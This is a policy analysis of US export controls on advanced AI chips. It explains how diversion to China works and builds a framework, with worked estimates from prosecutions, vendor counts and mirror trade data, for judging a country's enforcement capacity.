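# Assessing whether a country can enforce controls on advanced AI chips

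## How advanced chips are controlled and how they are diverted

Export controls on advanced AI chips require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain processors, or servers that contain them, to certain countries and customers. The main controls are American and chiefly target China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, and many go to data centres in third countries, so the controls' effectiveness depends heavily on whether those places can stop diversion. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer, use or place that its licence or the law does not allow. Typically, someone buys a server for a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and then resells it to a buyer in China.

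BIS (2023) justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. People concerned with AI safety have another reason to care where large amounts of compute (computing power) are located. Training a frontier model took thousands or even tens of thousands of chips in 2023, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Hardware on that scale is easier to count than software or skill, so governments that wanted to limit or inspect the most dangerous AI work would probably start with a record of who holds the chips.

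### What the controls cover

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. A second round, released on 17 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. On 15 January 2026 BIS began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that sellers still need a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

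Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification on the US control list, its final destination, who will use it and for what, according to BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for companies outside the United States. An item can fall under the regulations and still need no licence. Until the November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and Singapore, a server for an ordinary customer in either country needed no licence, so no US official had to review the sale beforehand. A sale to a Chinese-owned customer at the same address did need one, because the rules also consider where a company is headquartered. This headquarters test applies to companies from Macau and from "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, for these purposes, Hong Kong.

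In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Eligible chips had to have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that American customers would face no delay, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that the recipient would screen its remote users. A laboratory in the United States also had to test samples before shipment. The change applied only to exports from the United States. The rule kept the presumption of denial for an H200 that an owner in Malaysia wanted to send on to China, and for one bound for a Chinese company's site in Malaysia.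 An H200 in China is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless its route is known.

The May 2026 guidance cleared up confusion that BIS had created. In January 2025 the agency moved the headquarters test into a new worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that scheme. Some sellers then asked whether the older test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but allowed bona fide data centres to go on using the chips they held. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed supply-chain source put the number of chips that had passed through the gap in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already set out the requirement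 in a letter. The receiving country's customs service would have seen an ordinary import by a named buyer, so these deliveries reflect a failure of US enforcement rather than local enforcement.

### Why the rules reach goods already abroad

The US regulations cover every item of US origin "wherever located", according to BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope. They also cover foreign products in which controlled US parts make up more than a set share of the value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries.

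The important provision for AI chips is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to an item with no American parts. Under the version for advanced computing, the chip or computer must be in the listed control categories, and it must either be the direct product of specified US technology or software or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the item is going to a destination the rule covers, but this condition now excludes very little because the covered destinations include "any location worldwide". Chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and production tools, so the rule covers practically all leading AI chips, including those that Taiwanese plants make for American designers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's commentary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November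 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach.

US export rules do not bind the government of the country where the server is located. BIS says that a company that obeys US rules must still obey local law, and that obeying local law does not excuse it from US rules. BIS officials investigating abroad are to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. A state may have no list of controlled goods, a list that omits AI chips, or a law that does not cover goods in transit. In such a state, a resale that breaks US law can be legal, and a customs officer who suspects it may have no grounds to hold the shipment unless its papers are false. BIS can fine the reseller or cut it off from further US exports, but it has no officers of its own at the port with the power to seize the chips.

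### One server, from design to re-export

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders a server with eight Nvidia chips. Nvidia, a California company, designs the chips, knows their performance better than anyone, and can refuse a customer. BIS can also instruct Nvidia directly, as the letter to the company shows.

A foundry, most likely TSMC in Taiwan, then fabricates the chip, and a packaging company joins it to its memory and tests it. The foundry knows its client when Nvidia places the order. The risk at this stage is that a front company submits a design on behalf of a hidden Chinese owner. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packagers. The regulations presume that an advanced logic chip from these companies is a controlled data-centre chip, and the company has to rebut that presumption.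 Tolomia reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued in May 2026 that foundries no longer had to apply the extra scrutiny. The November 2026 rule has since narrowed the ways companies can rebut the presumption.

Next, an assembler builds the chips into a server, where the controls still apply to them. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers covers both the chips and products containing them. The assembler can turn down a suspicious buyer, and customs in the country of assembly can hold the shipment. A server shipped from a Taiwanese plant to Malaysia never passes through an American port, so American customs officers cannot inspect it.

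The assembler may sell through a distributor, and a freight forwarder arranges the transport. The distributor and the forwarder see details that the manufacturer does not, such as the delivery address and sometimes the source of payment. BIS tells forwarders and exporters to work together on compliance, but its definition of a forwarder covers only persons in the United States. A forwarder in Singapore still breaks US law if it sends a chip on without a required licence, but Singapore is responsible for routine supervision of its business.

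Malaysian customs clears the server on arrival. The data centre operator then takes charge of it and is best placed to know whether it stays in its rack. Before delivery, an outsider can roughly check whether the site has the power, cooling and floor space for the equipment it has ordered. BIS listed a mismatch as a warning sign in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. After delivery, outsiders soon have much less information. CNAS wrote in 2023 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be, and proposed a registry with random inspections.

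If the owner now sells the server to a buyer in China, the last officials with a realistic chance to stop it are those who control exports from Malaysia or from any country the server passes through on the way. Chinese customs has no duty to enforce American rules. The designer, the foundry and the assembler have already done their part, perhaps properly, so the outcome depends on the state whose enforcement capacity is being assessed.

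### Export, re-export, transit and transshipment

US law distinguishes three kinds of movement, and the kind affects who could have seen it. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so the goods may cross no border.

In customs law, transit means moving goods under customs control from one customs office to another. WCO's *Transit Handbook to Establish Effective Transit Schemes for LLDCs* (2014), a manual from the World Customs Organization, takes this definition from the Revised Kyoto Convention, a treaty on customs procedure. As a basic principle, officials let these goods through without collecting duties or applying economic restrictions. The treaty's transit chapter, in WCO's *Specific Annex E* (2008), also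 provides for approved companies to send or receive such goods at their own premises without presenting them at the customs office. These rules are meant to make trade cheap, and they allow a country to handle many shipments without inspecting them. Transshipment is a looser term for moving goods through one country on the way to another, often with a change of carrier or paperwork. A hub, such as Singapore or Hong Kong, is a place where large volumes of other countries' trade pass through in this way.

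US law treats an export that will transit other countries as an export to its final destination. If an American seller ships a server to Malaysia knowing that it will go on to Shenzhen, the seller has exported it to China, and the offence began in the United States. If a Malaysian owner decides a year later to sell the same server to Shenzhen, that is a re-export. If the owner sells it to a Chinese-owned company across town, that is an in-country transfer, which customs officers will not see. Investigators would need a visit, a tip or company records to find it.

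In an end-use check, officials visit to confirm that an item is at the location given in its paperwork and that its owner uses it as stated. CNAS distinguishes pre-licence checks, which test whether the buyer and the application are genuine, from post-shipment verifications. BIS made about 1,000 checks in 2021 across all the goods it controls, about nine in ten of them after shipment.

### How diverters work

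Morrison Foerster summarises three American prosecutions that illustrate how chips are diverted, though the details here are largely the prosecutors' account. The largest is Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. It targeted a network that allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Straw buyers ordered the chips, claiming that their customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips went to American warehouses, where people replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". One defendant has pleaded guilty.

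In another case, the defendants allegedly ordered chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip trade, and drew up fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand. ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it sold, allegedly routed shipments through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. It named forwarders as the final recipients, but its payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong that were not listed as recipients. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

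A country's appearance in these cases is not necessarily evidence about its enforcement. Thailand appears in two of them, but in Gatekeeper the relabelling took place in the United States, and a false Thai customer on an order form does not mean the goods passed through Thai customs. The ALX shipments are different because forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia allegedly handled them, giving local officials at least an opportunity to act. The cases also probably under-represent schemes that begin with a server already in Southeast Asia, because American prosecutors find it easiest to bring cases against people and companies in the United States.

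### Remote use

A Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it by renting computing time over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. Because no item moves, this differs from physical diversion, and for most of the period since 2022 companies widely treated it as lawful. How far it was lawful remains in dispute. In May 2025 BIS published a statement on restrictions that apply to some AI training. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would expressly extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing authority incomplete. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for chips that the seller knows are going to data centres supplying large amounts of compute to companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS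 (2026) presented this as bringing remote access into line with the rules on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

Someone judging a country needs to assess physical diversion and remote use separately because the evidence for them lies in different places. Signs of physical diversion appear in freight bookings, customs declarations and empty racks. Evidence of remote use is in rental contracts, customer accounts and access logs, most of which the data-centre operator holds. An inspector who finds every server in place has good evidence against diversion but still doesn't know who rents the machines. A Chinese laboratory that can rent what it needs has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium, so a stricter rule on renting may well lead to more attempts to smuggle chips.

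## What enforcement capacity means and how to break it into parts

How much controlled compute is diverted through a country depends on its exposure, its enforcement capacity and its willingness to enforce. Exposure is the amount of controlled compute entering the country and the demand for diverting it. Enforcement capacity is the state's ability to see, recognise, stop and punish diversion on its territory. Willingness is its readiness to use that ability, including to enforce rules that another state wrote. An assessor who mixes these up can conclude that a country has strong enforcement when it has little diversion only because its exposure is low.

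A small country with no chip trade can look safe because it has few chips to smuggle, even if it could not stop a shipment. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, rated sixteen countries on how easily a smuggler could buy chips there and, separately, on how easily the smuggler could ship them to China. They found no Nvidia or AMD distributor in Laos and judged buying there infeasible because large orders from tiny Laotian companies would alarm the seller. That rating reflects the Laotian market rather than the ability of Laotian customs, and one large data centre could change it. Singapore has a strong rule of law, but an export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that it was a likely smuggling hub because so many goods pass through. A ranking by number of smuggling cases would make Singapore look worse than Laos, although Singapore's officials are probably much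 better able to stop a shipment.

A state can also have the legal powers it needs but hold back from using them. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined how American allies could control chips and chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands already had the legal powers, Japan under a 1949 act. Both announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing them only in July and the Netherlands only in September. Chinese firms stockpiled in the meantime, and China's imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries. CSIS leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will caused the delay, but a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain it.

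Other states want to enforce controls but lack the capacity. Gahlaut (2019), in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation*, wrote of "willing but capability-challenged states" in discussing the resolution, which requires governments to control trade in materials for weapons of mass destruction. The Stimson Center's *Integrated Implementation of Strategic Trade Control Regimes* (2022) also treats limited state capacity and lack of political will as separate obstacles. The distinction matters because training and equipment mainly help states that are already willing to enforce controls.

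### From imports to leakage

A short formula connects these ideas:

diverted compute = inflow × share someone tries to divert × (1 − interdiction probability)

Inflow is the controlled compute that enters the country in a given period. An assessor can count it in chips or, to add up different models, in H100-equivalents (units equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100). Exposure is the amount of attempted diversion, which equals inflow multiplied by the share that someone tries to divert. Interdiction probability is the chance that the state stops an attempt. Chips that Nvidia refuses to sell, or that American officers seize in California, do not affect the country's result because they never enter it. Installed chips can leave years after they arrive, so an estimate for a single year should cover the existing stock as well as new imports. The formula does not cover remote use.

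Suppose one country imports 200,000 chips, someone tries to divert a tenth of them, and the state stops half of the attempts, so 10,000 chips get out. A second country imports 500 chips, someone again tries to divert a tenth, and the state stops none, so 50 get out. The first country leaks 200 times as many chips even though its enforcement is much stronger. If the second country imported 200,000 chips under the same conditions, it would leak 20,000.

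Official judgements about countries often reflect the whole formula. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited diversion risks when it extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand in November 2026. A well-run hub can be on such a list just because of the volume it handles, so the list is not a ranking of customs services.

### The four factors in interdiction probability

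To stop an attempt, a state must have the legal power to do so, see the attempt, recognise the goods as controlled, and act. A failure at any step lets the chips through, so the four chances multiply:

interdiction probability = chance it may lawfully stop × chance it sees × chance it recognises × chance it acts

Each factor applies only to attempts that have passed the previous step. Recognition, for example, is the chance that officials identify controlled chips in a shipment they have already noticed.

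Security engineers use the same structure for nuclear sites. Snell (2014), in training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, multiplies the chances that a sensor detects an intruder, that staff assess the alarm correctly, that guards arrive in time, and that they defeat the intruder. *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies* (Thompson, 2021) applies similar reasoning to nuclear material smuggled across borders. A scanner must be present, it must raise an alarm, and a follow-up inspection must find the source. Even with a perfect scanner, the chance of finding the material cannot exceed the success rate of the follow-up inspection.

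Legal power is the share of attempts that local law permits officials to stop. It is zero for a resale that is legal locally.

Seeing means learning of an attempt in time to stop it. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on authorising chips over mobile networks, describes recent American cases involving Malaysia and Singapore in which investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years later. In one, prosecutors allege that the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, sent more than $300 million of servers to China through the two countries. Police arrested the owner on 1 October 2026. Late discovery raises the detection rate, the share of diversion that ever becomes known, but does not change interdiction probability. The cases suggest that local officials saw little at the time, though an American indictment might not mention local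 suspicions.

Recognition can fail even when an official inspects a server in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly staged non-working replicas for an inspection, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already sent to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. They also point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

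Acting means holding the goods, and willingness matters most at this step. An officer who recognises a server may still release it for a bribe, because a superior objects, or because no prosecutor will take the case. Punishment comes too late to stop that shipment, so it isn't a separate factor here, but it affects how much people try to divert next time.

### A worked example

A state might have full legal power and officials who see 30 per cent of diversion attempts, recognise 40 per cent of what they see, and act on 80 per cent of what they recognise. These figures are illustrative. The interdiction probability is 1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096. If people try to divert 20,000 chips, the state stops about 1,920 and the other 18,080 get through. The table shows the effect of raising each weak factor to 1 while the others stay the same.

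| Improvement | Interdiction probability | Chips stopped | Chips that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 1,920 | 18,080 |
| Officials see every attempt | 0.32 | 6,400 | 13,600 |
| Officials recognise everything they see | 0.24 | 4,800 | 15,200 |
| Officials act on everything they recognise | 0.12 | 2,400 | 17,600 |

The lowest factor offers the most room for improvement. Perfect follow-through would stop 480 more chips, while perfect visibility would stop 4,480 more. Improvements also reinforce each other. If officials both saw every attempt and recognised everything they saw, the probability would be 0.8 and 4,000 chips would get through. That would stop 14,080 more chips, almost twice the combined gain from making each improvement alone.

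The table leaves out cost, which can reverse the order of priorities. Thompson estimates that American officers refer about 2 per cent of cars and 16 per cent of tractor-trailers from Mexico for closer inspection. He writes that referring 30 per cent or more of all vehicles would bring legitimate trade to a standstill or require an enormous increase in staff. A hub that tried to open every container would face a similar problem, so teaching officers to recognise servers might stop more chips for the same money.

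Because the chances multiply, several moderate weaknesses can also combine into a severe one. Snell warns that three steps with a chance of 0.55 each, "medium" on his scale, give a combined chance of only 0.17, or "very low". A state that is mediocre at every step may therefore stop very few violations.

### Deterrence

The example held the number of attempts fixed, but some people give up when the risk of losing their goods or their freedom rises. According to Thompson, smuggling becomes unprofitable for someone who cares only about expected money once the chance of failure exceeds gain ÷ (gain + loss). If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, the threshold is 0.2. At the worked example's 0.096 chance of failure, the loss would have to be more than nine times the gain to deter such a smuggler. Heavier punishment can therefore reduce diversion even if the state gets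 no better at stopping shipments.

People differ in what they will risk, so attempts fall gradually as the chance of detection rises. Thompson draws on earlier studies in which drug smugglers began to give up when that chance passed 0.30, with attempts then falling in a straight line to zero at 1.00. If the same pattern holds for the 20,000 chips, seizures are a poor way to judge countries. A state with an interdiction probability of 0.096 deters nobody and seizes 1,920 chips. A state with a probability of 0.93 deters nine-tenths of the attempts, seizes 1,860 of the remaining 2,000 chips, and lets 140 through. The two states would report nearly the same seizures, although the first lets through about 130 times as many chips.

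The thresholds may not carry over to chips. They rest on interviews with smugglers and on limited enforcement operations, largely against Colombian cocaine traffickers, and Thompson calls it a major assumption that they apply even to Mexican groups. A server dealer with a legitimate business to lose might stop at a lower threshold, though a front company that exists only to smuggle might not. Deterrence also depends on the risk smugglers perceive. Thompson calculates that a group needs about 40 observations to estimate a scanning rate to within 15 percentage points, so a network that moves a few large consignments a year may never learn the actual rate.

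### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying national averages for each factor can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of all diverted shipments come from careless diverters and half from careful ones. Officials see 60 per cent of the careless shipments and recognise 80 per cent of those they see. They see none of the careful shipments and would not recognise them if they did. The averages are 0.3 and 0.4, as in the worked example, and their product is 0.12. But officials see and recognise 24 per cent of all diverted shipments, twice the product, because the shipments that are easy to see are also easy to recognise. The product can instead be too high if the largest and most visible consignments have the best forged papers. An assessor should therefore ask how often officials recognise the shipments they see.

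A single cause can also weaken several factors. A bribed officer may choose not to look, fail to recognise the goods and decline to act. Thompson notes that bribery can bring a smuggler's perceived risk close to zero even at a border with many scanners. A government that doesn't want to enforce another country's rules may also leave its law unchanged and its inspectors untrained, which makes low willingness look like low capacity.

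Smugglers also adapt to enforcement. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a Philippine customs reform of 1990. The government had exempted shipments declared below $5,000 from inspection before departure, and importers had split up consignments to qualify. When it cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500, importers moved goods through duty-exempt export processing zones instead. Yang compared imports from the nine countries whose goods required inspection with imports from other countries. The shift to the zones amounted to 2.7 per cent of all imports from the inspected countries, and Yang could not rule out that total duty evasion had stayed the same. The shift was greater for goods with high tariffs and large volumes, where more money was at stake. Chips are valuable enough that smugglers would probably also pay for a new route.

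This is a reason to treat the gains in the table as upper limits. *Simulation of Adaptive Response* (Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter, 1993) modeled cocaine traffickers who could change routes and methods of transport, and similarly found that simple estimates of what interdiction achieves may be too optimistic when they ignore such changes.

### A state, a port or a free zone

The formula works for any territory, but the choice of territory can change the result. Suppose a country's main airport handles 80 per cent of its trade and stops 40 per cent of attempted diversions, while a free zone (an area with lighter customs rules) handles the rest and stops 2 per cent. Weighted by trade, the national rate is about 32 per cent, but a diverter who knows the difference will use the zone and face a risk of 2 per cent. The average should therefore be weighted by where diverters are likely to go. If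 they can switch easily, the rate at the weakest gateway is a better measure of the whole country's enforcement.

Assessing small units, such as a single border crossing, helps to find weaknesses. In two of the nuclear smuggling cases that Thompson reviewed, officials had stopped routine checks at the crossing the smugglers used, which a national count of scanners would not have shown. The state is still the right unit for assessing legal power where one law covers the whole territory, and for assessing willingness where ministers make the decision. Most licensing rules also apply by state, although the November 2026 rule exempts many sales to companies with headquarters in the United States.

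A smuggler could buy AI chips in one country and send them on through another, so an assessor should examine the countries along such a route together. Grunewald and Aird judged in 2023 that a smuggler could not feasibly buy the chips in Pakistan or Kazakhstan but could feasibly ship them to China from either. Two states that each stop 9.6 per cent of attempts would together stop about 18 per cent if their checks were independent, but fewer if the same false papers deceived both.

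## Estimating how much is diverted through a country

To learn whether a strict export law or a good corruption score goes with less diversion, an assessor needs an estimate of diversion that does not depend on the law or the score. Smugglers hide their shipments, so every estimate is indirect. Researchers have used three methods: adding up alleged cases and correcting for those nobody found, comparing the trade records of two countries, and subtracting the number of chips inspectors find from the number a company imported.

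### Adding up alleged cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most recent total. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. The estimate covers chips that physically entered the country and excludes servers abroad that Chinese companies rent.

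A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled in two ways, from evidence of diversion abroad and from evidence of sales inside China.

For diversion, it listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news investigations. The twelve entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e figure is larger because newer chips count for more. For example, 50,000 chips, mostly Nvidia B200s, equal about 111,000 H100e. The list omits attempts known to have failed. In the Janford Realtor case, prosecutors described 400 Nvidia A100s that reached China and two other attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 H200s, that law enforcement disrupted (Fortune, 2026). The total includes only the 400 A100s, as 126 H100e.

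Two entries make up about nine-tenths of the list. In the first, the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company. They allege specifically that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and less specifically that most of the rest did too. A Supermicro co-founder charged in the case has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune. The second entry is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold fewer chips than it imported. To account for the uncertainty, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips, went to China.

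It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports, using a factor centred on 80 per cent, and corrected for the detection rate. It gave that rate a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note in the same study puts the top at 60. The published figures come from a simulation that draws random values for each uncertain input thousands of times. The middle of each range gives a rough version by hand:

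(141,000 × 0.75) + (111,000 × 0.5) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e in known cases

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 after the discount for bad reports

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e in all

The simulation's median for this side is 530,000. The hand calculation gives 191,000 with a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.53 million with a rate of 10 per cent. The simulated interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for nearly all of its width.

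Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI drew on the rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It argued that detection is easier than interception because investigators who catch a repeat offender also uncover earlier shipments. The rate for chips could be lower, since one American export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, CNAS working paper).

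### Counting sellers in China

The resale-side estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year, a method Epoch AI took from Grunewald and Fist. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors that year and spoken to 25 of them. The central values are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which give about 118,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves, so the study assumed that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the total to roughly 144,000. It allowed for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 and, according to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion of chips entered China illicitly.

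This side gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion side, and got 660,000. The interval for the average starts at 290,000, higher than for either estimate alone, because errors on the two sides partly cancel. They cancel less if the sides share errors, as they probably do here, because five of the twelve cases on the diversion list also appear as evidence of resale and the same newspaper investigations inform both.

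Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS describes two smuggling routes in their simulation. In one, shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server builders, and re-export some of them.

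The two researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying the listings by these averages gives 98,400 chips, close to the 140,000 from the simulation, but Grunewald and Fist warn against relying on this. Only some sellers on one forum gave a quantity, some listings are probably fake, and the largest buyers have little reason to shop there. Their October 2023 forecast is another reason for caution about such models. It gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their central figure rose elevenfold once journalists began to find large cases.

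ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an estimate by Aqib Zakaria that extended the CNAS figure into 2025. The table gives medians and 90 per cent intervals from Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
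| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumed a newer mix, with Blackwell chips such as the B200 making up about half of the 2025 total. Their rough agreement only weakly confirms them, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI copied much of its resale model from the same paper. A mistake about Chinese vendors would therefore affect all three.

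These totals are not broken down by transit country, and dividing them among countries according to known cases is risky. Suppose 40,000 chips leak through each of two countries. The first has an active press and cooperative police, so half of its diversion becomes known, while only a tenth does in the second. An assessor who assumes that 25 per cent becomes known in both will estimate 80,000 chips for the first country and 16,000 for the second. This error is especially harmful because it penalises the country that investigates.

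Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of these chips in Chinese models. This is some evidence that Chinese developers use the chips, but it also doesn't show how many they use or which country the chips passed through, and a developer could have rented them abroad.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

Mirror statistics compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports, so they can be used even if no case of diversion has been discovered. Fisman and Wei (2003) used them in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* to study how importers evaded Chinese duties. For each product, they calculated an "evasion gap", the logarithm of Hong Kong's reported exports to China minus the logarithm of China's reported imports from Hong Kong. Across 1,663 products in 1998, a tax rate one percentage point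 higher was associated with a gap about 3 per cent larger.

They also found that importers relabelled goods as similar products with lower duties. For furniture, the average gap in 1996 was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed items within a category than for the least taxed. In 1997 China made the rates uniform, and the difference shrank to about 3 per cent.

The size of the gap was much less informative than how it varied with tax rates. The average gap was negative, so it could not be the actual amount missing. Hong Kong passed on other countries' goods worth more than five times its own direct exports to China, and Chinese customs wrongly recorded some of them as coming from Hong Kong. Fisman and Wei could still draw conclusions because there was no reason for such mistakes to be more common for highly taxed products.

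*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion. The exporting side has the motive to hide these goods, so smuggling shows up as imports without matching exports, whereas tariff evasion shows up as exports without matching imports.

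False descriptions could produce such a gap. The papers for shipments that Malaysian customs stopped in 2026 described servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), or as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). A server declared as a component when it leaves Malaysia is missing from Malaysia's recorded server exports, but the Chinese buyer may declare it correctly, since selling these chips is legal inside China. If the importer repeats the false description, there is no gap, so the method can also miss diversion.

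Three kinds of error can create or hide a gap without any smuggling.

**Product codes.** Countries classify goods with the same codes down to six digits, and no code covers only AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data service OEC, uses code 854231 for chips and 847180 for servers, and calls the chip code a proxy. Worldwide imports under the chip code came to $304 billion in 2023, including many ordinary processors. Two customs services can also put the same machine under different codes in good faith. An assessor can add neighbouring codes, such as those for computer parts, and see whether the gap between the two services' figures closes. If it does, either someone relabelled the goods or the services classify them differently, and the assessor can't tell which from the total.

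**Valuation.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values do not, but these costs are small compared with the price of an AI server. Markups matter more, since Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. If Chinese importers declared double the original price, the $3.8 billion would represent $1.9 billion of goods, and the gap would fall to $1.3 billion. Valuation could therefore explain more than half of the gap but probably not all of it.

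Chinese statistics in principle credit an import to the country where it was made, even when it arrives through another country. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a buyer in Singapore imported a server made in Johor and resold it to Shenzhen, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia correctly recorded an export to Singapore. An estimate based on the gap between the two countries' records would then attribute the diversion to Malaysia, although it happened in Singapore. The gap may also include servers with no controlled chips.

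The same rule can conceal diversion through Malaysia. A server built in Taiwan, installed in a Malaysian data centre and later smuggled to China should appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese. American officials worry most about this route, and a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese figures would miss it whenever Chinese customs recorded the origin correctly. The true amount diverted through Malaysia could therefore be above or below $3.2 billion.

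The gap can still be converted into a rough number of chips. In Epoch AI's case list, the Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e, and the H100s in an earlier consignment cost $25,000 each. At those prices, a gap of $3.2 billion is 128,000 to 180,000 H100e. If the declared values included a doubled price, the gap falls to $1.3 billion, or 52,000 to 73,000 H100e. Across both cases, Malaysia's share of Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e would be 8 to 27 per cent, assuming that every missing server held AI chips and left through Malaysia.

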